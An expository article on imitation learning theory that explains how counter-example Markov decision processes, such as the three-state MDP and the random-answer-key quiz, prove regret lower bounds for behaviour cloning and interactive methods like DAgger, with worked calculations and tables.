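# Counter-example Markov decision processes in imitation learning: how they prove failure, and why simple ones prove more

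## Learning from expert trajectories, and what it means for it to fail

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert, who may be a person or another program. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games, usually because demonstrating a task is easier than defining a numerical reward for it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, which a person can easily demonstrate but for which it is hard to design a reward function that works. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, finds good behaviour by trial and error, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that its model-free algorithms often need more trials than are practical on a real robot.

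Copying an expert also has problems, and theorists have learned much of what they know about them from environments small enough to work through by hand.

### A car on a straight road

Theorists describe such an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

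Suppose a car drives along a straight road with a ditch on either side. Its possible states are centre, left edge, right edge and ditch, and its actions are steer left, go straight and steer right. Steering moves the car over by one position, so steering left from the centre takes it to the left edge, and steering left again puts it in the ditch, where it stays whatever it does. Every next state in this example is certain, but the model also allows for chance, such as the effect of ice on the road. The car earns a reward of 1 for each step on the road and 0 for each step in the ditch.

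The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode. Here H is 10. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It may use the same learned parameters at every step, which theorists call parameter sharing, or a separate rule for each step.

The expert in this example starts at the centre, goes straight ten times and collects a total reward of 10. It would steer back if it were at an edge, but it never reaches one. Its trajectory therefore consists of "centre, straight" repeated ten times. The trajectory does not include rewards, and in the standard setting the learner does not know the transition probabilities either. The expert does not have to be the best possible driver, and Foster and colleagues let it be any policy.

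### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from expert trajectories. It applies ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. The learner has a class of policies it can represent, such as all settings of the weights in a neural network, and it picks the one with the lowest loss on the recordings. The expert is called realizable if its policy is in that class; otherwise, the learner is misspecified.

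Two losses matter for the theory. Take n trajectories, and write sᵢₕ and aᵢₕ for the state and the expert's action at step h of trajectory i. The error-count loss is the share of recorded steps at which the policy picks a different action from the expert:

error count(π) = (1/nH) Σᵢ Σₕ 1[π(sᵢₕ) ≠ aᵢₕ]

Here 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The log loss uses the probability π(a | s) that the policy gives to action a in state s:

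log loss(π) = Σᵢ Σₕ log( 1 / π(aᵢₕ | sᵢₕ) )

The difference appears even in the car example. A policy that gives "straight" a probability of 0.9 at the centre has a log loss of about 0.11 per step, and one that gives it 0.51 has a log loss of about 0.67. If both take their most probable action, both have an error count of zero. A policy that gives probability zero to any recorded action has infinite log loss, so behaviour cloning will not select it, however good it is elsewhere.

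The policy with the lowest log loss is also the one under which the recorded trajectories, taken whole, are most probable. This is because a trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy. Foster and colleagues start from this fact to show that, under certain conditions, using the log loss keeps regret from growing with the square of the horizon.

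Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training a language model to predict the next token with the log loss is also behaviour cloning. The expert is the writers of the training text, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text.

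### The learner's actions decide which states come next

A wrong turn of the wheel changes what the driver sees next, whereas a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Driving therefore breaks the usual assumption of supervised learning that training and test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that behaviour cloning minimises the loss over the states that the expert's policy produces, but the learner has to perform in the states that its own policy produces. The literature calls this mismatch covariate shift or distribution shift.

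Suppose the cloned policy goes straight at the centre with probability 0.99 and steers left with probability 0.01. Its error rate on the expert's states is only 1%, but the chance of at least one wrong turn is about 10% over 10 steps and about 63% over 100. What happens after a wrong turn depends on how the policy behaves at the left edge, where there is no data. Of two policies with the same training loss, one may steer back and lose nothing, while the other may steer left again and spend the rest of the episode in the ditch.

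Something very similar happened in a real van. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer using about five minutes of a person's driving. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the network was never shown how to recover from being off-centre. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each camera image by up to 1.25 metres and rotated it by up to 6 degrees, producing 14 extra views. A simple steering model calculated the correct wheel position for each.

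ALVINN also had a different version of the problem on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network had come to rely on the ditch to decide where to steer, and when it drove the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side.

Behaviour cloning can still succeed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports tasks that robots learned from recorded human demonstrations and that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not solve. It also warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control, and advises looking for the cause of a failure in factors such as data coverage rather than blaming supervised learning itself.

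### Asking the expert, or inferring the reward

Pomerleau could invent recovery examples because the geometry of a road is simple. Where it is not, one can ask the expert. This is interactive imitation, and its best-known algorithm is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. In its plain form it runs as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recordings.
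2. The current policy performs the task, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in every state that the policy reached.
3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the driving example, the car drifts to the left edge during some round, the expert labels that state "steer right", and the next policy is trained on an example that the original recordings lacked. In one version, the expert takes the controls part of the time in the early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes and reach states that later ones never visit.

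Ross and colleagues tried this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Under behaviour cloning, the number of falls per lap did not decrease as the human expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which collected one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario pressed up against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance away, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

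This approach requires an expert who stays available throughout training. How much the expert's advice helps depends on what Foster and colleagues call recoverability, which is the most total reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the car, a wrong turn at the centre loses nothing because the expert steers back, but a wrong turn at the edge on the first step loses 9 of the 10 available points. If a tow truck put the car back on the road after one step, the largest possible loss would drop to 1 point.

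A different approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to work out what the expert is trying to achieve. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe it as learning why the expert acts as it does, whereas behaviour cloning learns only how. In the formulation of *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the reward, and looks for a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the centre line, and the learner adjusts the weights until the best policy for them accumulates the same features, on average, as the expert does. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the recovered reward then produces the final policy. Behaviour cloning does not need access to the environment,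 but this last step assumes that the agent can interact with it, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The car's trajectory also fits a driver who wants to stay on the road just as well as one who wants to stay in the centre. More laps of the same road will not distinguish the two. A road that slopes to the left might, because a driver who cares about the centre will keep steering back to it, while one who cares only about staying on the road may let the car ride along the edge. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent results showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can resolve the ambiguity.

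### Regret, and three senses of "fail"

To compare these methods one needs a measure of how well the learner does. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode. The regret is

J(expert) − J(learner)

If the car steers left at steps 4 and 5, it is in the ditch from step 6 on and collects 5 where the expert collects 10. Regret averages such shortfalls over everything that chance might bring. It can even be negative, since the expert may be mediocre. (Some authors use other words. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, call the same quantity suboptimality, and the "no-regret" in the title of the DAgger paper refers to something else, namely a learner's average loss over many rounds compared with the best single policy in hindsight.)

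The learner never sees the reward, so a useful guarantee has to hold for every possible reward. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that if the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the state includes the whole history so far, the largest possible regret equals the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of trajectories. Imitating well for every possible reward therefore means reproducing the expert's whole distribution of trajectories.

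So what does it mean to say that imitation fails? At least three things, and they call for different evidence.

**Regret may stay large however much data there is.** Suppose the learner's policy class is so crude that every policy in it steers left at the centre at least 1% of the time. The learner then never stops making wrong turns, and no number of expert laps provides an example of the left edge. This may have happened with the kart, because its steering rule was a simple linear function of the pixels. A calculation in an MDP can establish what would happen with 20 billion recorded steps, which an experiment with some 20,000 cannot.

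**The data needed may grow too fast with the horizon.** In this case, regret eventually goes to zero as the number of trajectories n grows, but too slowly when the horizon H is long. If regret shrinks like H/n, going from 10 steps to 1,000 takes 100 times as many trajectories for the same regret, and if it shrinks like H²/n, it takes 10,000 times as many. Some growth is expected when every step can earn a point, because the total at stake also grows. Theorists call it compounding error when the loss grows faster than the horizon, because one mistake leads to states where more mistakes follow.

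**Imitation may be computationally impractical even when the data are sufficient.** Rohatgi and colleagues found this for misspecified learners. They compare the learner's distance from the expert with that of the best policy in its class, using the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how far apart two distributions are). One estimator keeps the ratio of these two distances below a constant at any horizon, so the trajectories contain enough information. But the estimator is impractical because it has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation together, over products of H terms. For a simplified model of text generation, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can keep the ratio below a constant as the horizon grows.

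A counter-example MDP is an MDP, or a family of them, constructed to show that a stated claim about a learner is false. Such claims are usually universal. A typical one is that a method's regret stays below a given bound in every MDP, with every expert of a certain kind. A single MDP and expert that meet the claim's conditions but produce regret above the bound disprove it, even if that MDP would never arise in practice.

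## What a counter-example refutes: a bound, one algorithm, a class of algorithms, or all of them

The standard counter-example in imitation learning is a three-state MDP in which a tiny error rate causes large regret. It accompanies a bound on that regret, and it is hard to understand what the example proves without knowing how the bound is derived.

### From error rate to regret

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the regret of behaviour cloning is at most eH² when the expert is deterministic and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Here H is the horizon, and e is the learner's error rate averaged over all the states the expert might encounter, not only those in the recorded trajectories.

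The proof follows the learner up to its first mistake:

1. Start the learner and the expert in the same state and give them the same luck, so that they reach the same next state whenever they take the same action. Until they first disagree, they visit the same states and earn the same rewards.
2. The first disagreement therefore happens in a state that the expert also reaches. Its probability at step h is at most eₕ, the learner's error rate at that step.
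3. A disagreement at step h can cost at most the reward of that step and all later ones, which is H − h + 1.

Adding up over the steps gives

regret ≤ Σₕ eₕ (H − h + 1) ≤ H Σₕ eₕ = eH²

The final equality holds because e is the average of the eₕ, so they add up to eH. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, proved the same bound at about the same time with a shorter argument. If the error rate is at most e at every step, the chance of any disagreement in an episode is at most eH, and an episode with a disagreement can lose at most H points.

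The second inequality can be loose because it treats every mistake as if it happened on the first step. When the errors are spread evenly over the episode, the sum is eH(H + 1)/2, about half the bound. When they all fall on the first step, as in Ross and Bagnell's example, the inequality holds with equality.

### Three states that reach the bound

The lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) and *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) both work through the example. It has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Every episode starts in s₀. The expert plays a₁ there, moves to s₁, and stays in s₁ by playing a₂ until the episode ends. In Janson's version, each step in s₁ gives a reward of 1, so the expert's total reward is H − 1.

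A faulty policy plays a₂ in s₀ with probability eH and otherwise plays the correct action, a₁. In the other two states it always plays a₂. After the wrong choice in s₀ it lands in s₂, where playing a₂ earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The expert would play a₁ in s₂ but never goes there, so the policy's error in s₂ does not count towards the error rate. The error in s₀ affects one of the H steps, so the error rate is eH × 1/H = e. The regret is eH(H − 1). Sokolov uses costs instead of rewards and includes a cost for the first step, so the regret there is exactly eH².

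With e = 0.01 and H = 100, the probability eH equals 1, so the policy loses all the reward in every episode even though it agrees with the expert on 99% of the expert's steps.

In a less extreme example, the car from earlier drives on a road so narrow that any wrong action lands it in the ditch for good, and its policy makes a mistake with probability e = 0.01 at every step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹ and loses H − t + 1 points. The expected loss is the sum of the products of these two terms over all H steps, which is about 37 points for 100 steps. Rajaraman and colleagues use this sum to explain informally where the H² comes from.

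| Where the errors fall (e = 0.01, H = 100) | Expected loss out of 100 |
|---|---|
| On any step, each costing only that step's point | 1 |
| On any step, the first one ending all reward | 37.2 |
| All on the first step, ending all reward | 100 |

The quadratic growth is easier to see with fewer errors. At e = 0.001, the car loses 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, almost four times as much. At e = 0.01, doubling the number of steps only triples the loss, because the car has usually crashed already and cannot lose more than H.

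Errors can accumulate even when the program can recover from them. Sokolov describes an older example, credited to Kääriäinen, in which a program labels the items of a sequence and uses each label to predict the next. All the true labels are the same, and at each position the program switches from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, with probability 0.01. Once wrong, it tends to stay wrong for many items, so over 100 items it gets about 29 wrong, where one might have expected 1.

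### Behaviour cloning does not fail in that MDP

Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that behaviour cloning has zero regret in the three-state MDP after a single expert trajectory, rather than the eH² one might expect.

That trajectory contains the expert's actions in s₀ and s₁. A learner that copies both never leaves the expert's path, so its action in s₂ doesn't matter. Sokolov infers from the faulty policy's low error rate that behaviour cloning could have found it, and Janson assumes that supervised learning returns it. But a policy that always plays a₁ in s₀ fits the recording better, so behaviour cloning would return the faulty policy only if the policy class contained no better fit.

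The MDP does refute any substantially better inequality between error rate and regret. For example, regret cannot always be at most 50eH, because it is 99eH in the three-state MDP with H = 100. A bound of 500eH is consistent with the example at that horizon but fails at H = 1,000. Ruling out every constant requires a version of the example for every horizon.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) states that there is an MDP in which the worst-case ratio of regret to error rate is of order H². This ratio does not include a number of trajectories, so the result left open whether every learner needs an amount of data that grows with H². Rajaraman and colleagues answered that question with a different construction.

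Foster and colleagues separate the usual argument into two parts. The first bounds the error rate in terms of the number of trajectories, and the second converts the error rate into regret. Each bound is tight by itself, but the combined bound may not be, because the MDP and policy that are worst for one may not be bad for the other. In the three-state MDP, for example, a single trajectory would rule out the policy that makes the conversion tight. Foster and colleagues still regard the combined bound as tight for behaviour cloning, but they describe it as "algorithm-dependent (as opposed to information-theoretic)", so a different learner might do better with the same trajectories.

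### Four claims and what refutes each

Writing down the claim that the example is supposed to refute clears up much of the confusion. In the table, B is the regret the claim allows, "MDP" includes the choice of expert, ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is".

| Target | Claim | Refutation |
|---|---|---|
| An inequality | In every MDP, every policy with error rate e has regret at most B | ∃ MDP ∃ policy: error rate e, regret above B |
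| A named algorithm | In every MDP, this algorithm has regret at most B after n trajectories | ∃ MDP: the algorithm's regret is above B |
| A class of policies | In every MDP, some policy in the class has regret at most B | ∃ MDP ∀ policies in the class: regret above B |
| Every learner | Some learner has regret at most B in every MDP after n trajectories | ∀ learners ∃ MDP: the learner's regret is above B |

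The three-state MDP refutes an inequality, whether or not any algorithm would produce the faulty policy. Refuting an algorithm takes more work because it requires tracing what the algorithm does with data from the MDP.

### An MDP built against two algorithms

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) constructs an MDP in which behaviour cloning and an interactive algorithm, STAGGER, both fail, while a combination of the two, WARM-STAGGER, succeeds. STAGGER is a variant of DAgger in which the expert labels one randomly chosen state from each episode the learner plays. WARM-STAGGER works the same way but starts from recorded trajectories and considers only policies that agree with them.

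The setting resembles a walk along a cliff:

- **The edge** has N₀ states. The expert's action usually leads to another edge state and occasionally to a safe slope. Any other action sends the agent over the cliff for the rest of the episode.
- **The slope** has N₁ states, far more than the edge. The expert's action leads back to the edge, and any other action leads to a rest area.
- **The rest area** is a single state. The expert's action there leads back to the edge, and any other action leaves the agent where it is.

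Each step on the edge or the slope earns 1. A step in the rest area earns 1 only if the agent takes the expert's action. The expert visits the slope about eight times per episode and never enters the rest area.

Behaviour cloning fails because it never learns how to leave the rest area. With fewer than N₁/160 trajectories, the recordings cover no more than a tenth of the slope with probability at least 1/2. In that case, the cloned policy reaches the slope in the first fifth of the episode with probability at least 0.79, and the state it reaches there is missing from the recordings with probability 0.9. With probability 0.9, it picks the wrong action there and keeps doing so in the rest area, which loses at least 0.8H points. Li and Zhang multiply these three probabilities by the loss and get just over H/2.

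STAGGER has the opposite problem. Its early policies have not learned how to act on the edge and fall off almost at once, so they spend most of each episode at the bottom of the cliff, where the expert gives most of its labels. In each episode, the chance of getting a label for a new edge state is at most 2/H. After HN₀/12 labels, there is still at least an even chance that the learner has labels for less than a third of the edge states, in which case it again loses at least half the reward.

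WARM-STAGGER learns what to do on the edge from the recordings, and needs few trajectories for this because the edge has few states. Its first policy then walks safely until it reaches the slope, where it makes a mistake and gets stuck in the rest area. This helps the learner, because a state chosen at random from that episode will probably be the rest area, and one label there is enough to learn the way out. The learner doesn't need to learn what to do on most of the slope, since mistakes there no longer do any harm.

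With 200 edge states, 32,000 slope states and a horizon of 1,000, the proof implies that behaviour cloning with fewer than 200 trajectories has at least an even chance of losing half the reward, as does STAGGER with up to 16,666 labels. WARM-STAGGER has at least an even chance of matching the expert after two trajectories and three labels. This saving over STAGGER depends on the long horizon. At a horizon of 100, WARM-STAGGER needs 17 trajectories, or 1,700 recorded steps, while the proof rules out STAGGER only up to 1,666 labels, so the theorem guarantees no saving unless a live label costs more than a recorded step.

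Li and Zhang also simulated a smaller variant, with 1,000 slope states, a horizon of 100 and reward only on the edge. Behaviour cloning still did badly when its recordings covered about 80% of the slope, because the recordings never included the rest area.

Li and Zhang's proof assumes that each learner copies the expert in labelled states and chooses uniformly at random among all the actions everywhere else. Their MDP has at least 10H actions, so a random guess is nearly always wrong. But behaviour cloning itself doesn't specify what to do in unseen states, so policies with the same training loss can behave differently there. Suppose a cloner always plays action 7 in unseen states, and action 7 happens to be the way out of the rest area. Once its recordings cover the edge, it loses nothing. The theorem is therefore about behaviour cloning with random guessing. Defeating the cloner that plays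 action 7 would require renumbering the actions, which gives a different MDP.

A counter-example can also refute a single modification of an algorithm. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) prepares a cloned policy for later reinforcement learning, which needs a policy that tries a variety of actions. In the paper's MDP, adding variety by mixing the cloned policy with random actions loses reward. Half of all episodes start in a state where the agent earns its reward only by playing a₁ at every step. If the policy acts at random 2% of the time, choosing a₁ or a₂ with equal probability, it loses the reward in about 63% of those episodes when H = 100.

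Less noise would avoid this, but the MDP also has rare starting states in which the expert plays both actions equally often. The recordings may contain only one of the two, and the cloned policy then gives the other zero probability. A tiny amount of noise barely raises that probability. This is an argument against uniform noise as a remedy, but another way of adding variety might still work.

### Ruling out a class of policies

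A single MDP can also show that infinitely many policies fail if they share a limitation. For example, a corridor alternates between two kinds of rooms, A and B. The expert goes left in A and right in B, earning 1 per step, and a wrong turn ends all reward. The learner is limited to policies that cannot distinguish A from B, so each policy goes left with some fixed probability p in every room.

If the episode starts in A, the chance of still being on course is p after one step, p(1 − p) after two and p²(1 − p) after three. The best choice of p, about 0.73, earns less than 1.2 points on average however long the episode, while the expert earns H. No algorithm that returns a policy from this class can avoid this failure, whatever loss it minimises and however many trajectories it has.

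The result applies only to policies in the class. A policy that observes the type of room succeeds, and so does one that ignores the rooms and alternates left and right. When a theorem rules out a class, it therefore helps to check first whether the policies people use belong to it. This matters for robots with continuous actions, where one well-known negative result covers learners that return smooth, deterministic policies.

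### Why no single MDP defeats every learner

No MDP is so difficult that every learner fails in it. For any MDP and its expert, consider the learner that ignores its data and always returns that expert's policy. Its regret is zero in that MDP, though it would do terribly in almost any other. Excluding this learner by definition would be awkward, because sensible learners also have built-in preferences, and some of these will happen to be right.

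To refute all algorithms, a proof can use at least two MDPs that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose that each episode has a 1% chance of starting at a fork and that the learner has 100 trajectories. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, none of them includes the fork. In the first MDP, the expert goes left at the fork and the road on the right earns nothing. The second MDP swaps left and right at the fork and is otherwise identical.

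If the recordings do not include the fork, they contain no information about which MDP they came from. If the learner goes left with probability p, it loses on average (1 − p)H at the fork in the first MDP and pH in the second. These losses add up to H for any p, so the average regret over the two MDPs is at least 0.37 × 0.01 × H/2, which is about 0.18 when H = 100. The regret in at least one of the two MDPs must be at least this large.

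Foster and colleagues prove a result of this form with two states, two actions, two possible rewards and two possible experts. For any learner, including one that can question the expert during training, some choice of reward and expert makes the expected regret at least a constant times H/n. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) needs four related problems because its bound has two parts, one from limited data and one from rounding continuous actions to a finite set. A learner may do well in some of the four, but in at least one its regret is of order H/n plus H times the rounding error.

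A lower bound for "every learner" covers only learners with a certain kind of access. A learner that knows the transition probabilities, or can ask the expert about any state, has information that a behaviour cloner lacks, so a lower bound for learners that see only trajectories does not automatically apply to it.

### Choosing the MDP before or after the learner

The fork proves that for every learner there is an MDP in which that learner fails, if failing means having a regret of at least 0.18. Reversing the order gives a stronger claim, that there is a single MDP in which every learner fails, and this claim is false. Rajaraman and colleagues state their lower bound in the first order, so that for any learner there exist an MDP and a deterministic expert for which the regret is at least the stated size.

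This is like a game in which the learner commits to a method and an opponent then picks the MDP. The opponent knows the method but not the outcomes of the method's random choices. In the fork example, it knows p but does not know which way the learner will turn on a given day. If it could see the turn before placing the reward, it could defeat any learner by putting the reward on the other road, so the result would be worthless.

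In Foster and colleagues' theorem, the states, actions and transition probabilities are fixed in advance, and only the reward and the expert are chosen after the learner has committed. The opponent needs to hold back only one binary choice. Fixing the rest in advance makes the theorem stronger, because the bound holds even for a learner that knows exactly how its environment works but not which expert it is imitating.

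The opponent also chooses the MDP after the number of trajectories is fixed. In the fork example, the fork appears in one episode out of 100 because the learner has 100 trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories, the opponent would choose a rarer fork, one episode in 1,000, and the lower bound would fall to about 0.018. If the opponent had to keep the original fork, 1,000 trajectories would almost certainly include it, and the lower bound would fall to about 0.00002. A lower bound of order H/n therefore describes the worst MDP for each number of trajectories, and regret in any particular MDP may shrink much faster. A real robot's regret can fall faster than H/n as demonstrations are added without contradicting the theorem.

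Finally, a result about every learner depends on what counts as failure. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an example in which a learner can earn the full reward with no data, yet no learner can reproduce the demonstrator. This can happen, for instance, when there are 2m equally likely yes-or-no questions, either answer to each is acceptable, and the demonstrator has an arbitrary fixed answer to every one. After m demonstrations, at least half of the questions are still new, and the learner can only guess how the demonstrator would answer them. On average, its answers are at least 1/4 from the demonstrator's in total variation distance, but its regret is zero because every answer is acceptable. Such a theorem rules out copying the demonstrator's choices but not earning the full reward.

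## How a hard environment is built and its loss calculated

Every learner loses reward at the fork in the previous section, but only on the order of H/n, because an episode contains at most one fork. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a loss of order H²/n for every learner. In their MDP the agent may meet an unfamiliar choice at any step, and a single wrong action ends all reward.

### A quiz with a random answer key

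The MDP works like a quiz in which the first wrong answer eliminates the player. The states are the questions and the actions are the possible answers. A version with 12 states and 2 actions has these parts:

- There is one common question and there are ten rare ones. At the first step, the environment draws a question at random. Each rare question has probability 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of expert trajectories, and the common question has the remaining probability. With 1,000 trajectories, that is about 0.1% for each rare question and 99% for the common one.
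- A right answer earns 1 point, and the environment then draws the next question afresh with the same probabilities.
- A wrong answer earns nothing and leads to the twelfth state, a dead end with no exit and no reward.
- A separate coin flip decides the right answer to each question at each step. The right answer to the same question may therefore be "a" at step 37 and "b" at step 38.

The expert knows the whole answer key, never makes a mistake and collects H points. The learner has only the 1,000 recordings.

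### From missing recordings to lost points

At any one step, the chance that a given rare question appears in none of the 1,000 recordings is (1000/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. On average, 3.68 of the ten rare questions are missing from the recordings of that step. Recordings of the same questions at other steps don't help, because separate coin flips decided those answers.

When the learner plays, the probability of meeting a question that is missing for the current step is

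u = (|S| − 2) × 1/(n + 1) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ = 10 × 0.000999 × 0.368 = 0.00368

Here |S| is the number of states. The formula subtracts two to exclude the dead end and the common question, which is practically certain to be in the recordings.

Faced with a missing question, the learner can only guess. The recordings are equally probable whichever way that coin fell, so each answer is right with probability 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. The probability of a mistake at each step is therefore

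e = u × (1 − 1/|A|) = 0.00184

As with the car on the narrow road, the learner earns the point for step t only if it has made no mistake so far, which has probability (1 − e)ᵗ. So the regret is

H − [(1 − e) + (1 − e)² + … + (1 − e)ᴴ]

For H = 100, the terms in the brackets add up to 91.3 and the regret is 8.7 points. For H = 200, they add up to 167.2 and the regret is 32.8. Doubling the horizon has multiplied the loss by about 3.75. (The formula also behaves as it should in the simple cases. The regret is zero when e = 0, H when e = 1, and e when the quiz has a single step.)

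These figures are averages over all possible answer keys, and no learner can achieve a lower average. As with the fork, any learner must therefore lose that much or more on at least one key, although the proof does not identify which one. With 11 questions and 100 steps, there are 2¹¹⁰⁰ possible keys.

The general bound follows from the same steps. The factor (n/(n + 1))ⁿ never falls below 0.367, so with two or more actions e is at least about 0.18(|S| − 2)/(n + 1). Now consider only mistakes in the first half of the episode. As long as eH is at most 1, the chance of making one is at least eH/4, and it costs at least H/2 points. The regret is therefore at least eH²/8. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to fail and the other from what a failure costs. Substituting the value of e gives a constant times

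|S|H²/n

If eH is greater than 1, the learner has probably failed by the middle of the episode and loses a fixed fraction of H. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore state the bound as the smaller of H and |S|H²/n, up to a constant.

That constant matters when calculating the actual loss. In the example, |S|H²/n is 120, more than the 100 points available, while the true average loss is 8.7. The inequalities in the published proof guarantee a loss of at least 4.2 points at H = 100 and 15.4 at H = 200, about half the exact values, because they count only unfamiliar states that the learner meets in the first half of the episode.

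A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the loss. If a state has probability x at some step, the chance that all n recordings miss it and the learner then reaches it is x(1 − x)ⁿ, which is at most 4/(9n). If the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning that copies every recorded action therefore has an error rate of at most 4|S|/(9n) in any MDP. By the previous section's inequality between error rate and regret, its regret is at most 4|S|H²/(9n). So in the worst case, no learner restricted to recordings can improve on behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor.

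The expression x(1 − x)ⁿ is largest at x = 1/(n + 1), which is why the construction uses that value. With 1,000 recordings, a question ten times as common would almost certainly appear in them and would add almost nothing to the loss. A question ten times as rare would usually be missing, but the learner would meet it so seldom that it would add only a quarter as much loss as a question with the chosen probability.

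### What happens when a part is missing

Changing the parts of the quiz one at a time shows that each is necessary for the quadratic growth. All figures below are for 12 states, 2 actions and 1,000 trajectories.

| Version of the quiz | Loss out of 100 | Loss out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.7 | 32.8 |
| No dead end: a wrong answer costs one point and the quiz goes on | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| No fresh draw: the first question stays for the whole episode | 0.36 | 0.73 |
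| One answer per question for all steps, with rarer questions to compensate | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| No rare questions | 0 | 0 |

Without the dead end, the learner makes just as many guesses, but each wrong guess loses only one point. The loss is then eH, so doubling the horizon only doubles the loss.

Without the fresh draw, the learner meets an unfamiliar question in 0.37% of episodes instead of having a 0.37% chance at every step. In those episodes it fails almost immediately, since it has to guess again at each step, but in the rest it plays perfectly.

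It is easy to overlook that each question has a separate answer at each step. If every question had one answer throughout, each recording would offer 100 chances to see it, and a question of probability 1/1,001 would almost never be missing from 1,000 recordings. The designer of the MDP could make the rare questions 100 times rarer in response, which gives the figures in the fourth row. The loss is then of order |S|H/n. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that log-loss behaviour cloning avoids quadratic growth when parameters are shared across steps and the expert is deterministic. They note that the quadratic bound still holds for policies with a separate rule for each step, because there is H times as much to learn.

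The proof uses a random answer key because a fixed one could happen to match a learner's default guess. For example, if the right answer were always "a", a learner that plays "a" whenever it is unsure would guess correctly every time.

### Why asking the expert does not help

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies even to interactive algorithms such as DAgger. Their interactive learner plays n episodes in training, sees the expert's action in every state it visits, and may change its policy between episodes.

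The only unfamiliar state a mistake can lead to is the dead end, where every action is equally useless. A learner that takes a wrong action at step 5 of a practice episode learns nothing from the remaining 95 steps. It learns most by following the expert's advice for the whole episode, and after n such episodes it has n expert trajectories, the same data a behaviour cloner starts with.

Experimenting makes the learner more likely to meet a question it has not seen. If half of the 1,000 practice episodes have ended in the dead end before step 60, the learner has seen only 500 questions at that step, and the probability of meeting an unseen one there rises from 0.0037 to 0.0061.

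The result depends on how severe the penalty is. A wrong answer on the first step loses all H points, so recoverability is as bad as it can be. The result also depends on how the learner may query the expert. If the learner could ask about any question at any step, 1,100 queries would reveal the entire answer key for H = 100, whereas the recordings contain 100,000 labelled steps and still leave gaps. An expert who remained available during the scored episodes after training could also supply the missing answers.

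The bound also does not apply to a learner that knows the transition probabilities. Only the right answer avoids the dead end, so such a learner could work out the answer key from those probabilities. For learners of this kind, Rajaraman and colleagues use a different MDP, in which the learner never leaves its starting state, the transitions are the same for all experts, and only the rewards depend on the answer key. This MDP gives a lower bound of order |S|H/n.

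### Two candidates instead of 2¹¹⁰⁰

A proof can also use just two possible experts, as Foster and colleagues show with two states, x and y, and two actions, a and b. Each episode starts in y with a small probability Δ and in x otherwise, and it remains in its starting state whatever the agent does. One expert always plays a, and the other plays a in x and b in y. The agent earns no reward in x, but in y it earns 1 point for each step where its action matches the expert's.

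A mistake does much less damage in this MDP than in the quiz, because a wrong action loses one point and doesn't affect the next state. Every learner still loses something, for the same reason as at the fork. A policy's regrets against the two experts add up to ΔH, and the training data are the same for both experts unless an episode starts in y, which the learner cannot cause.

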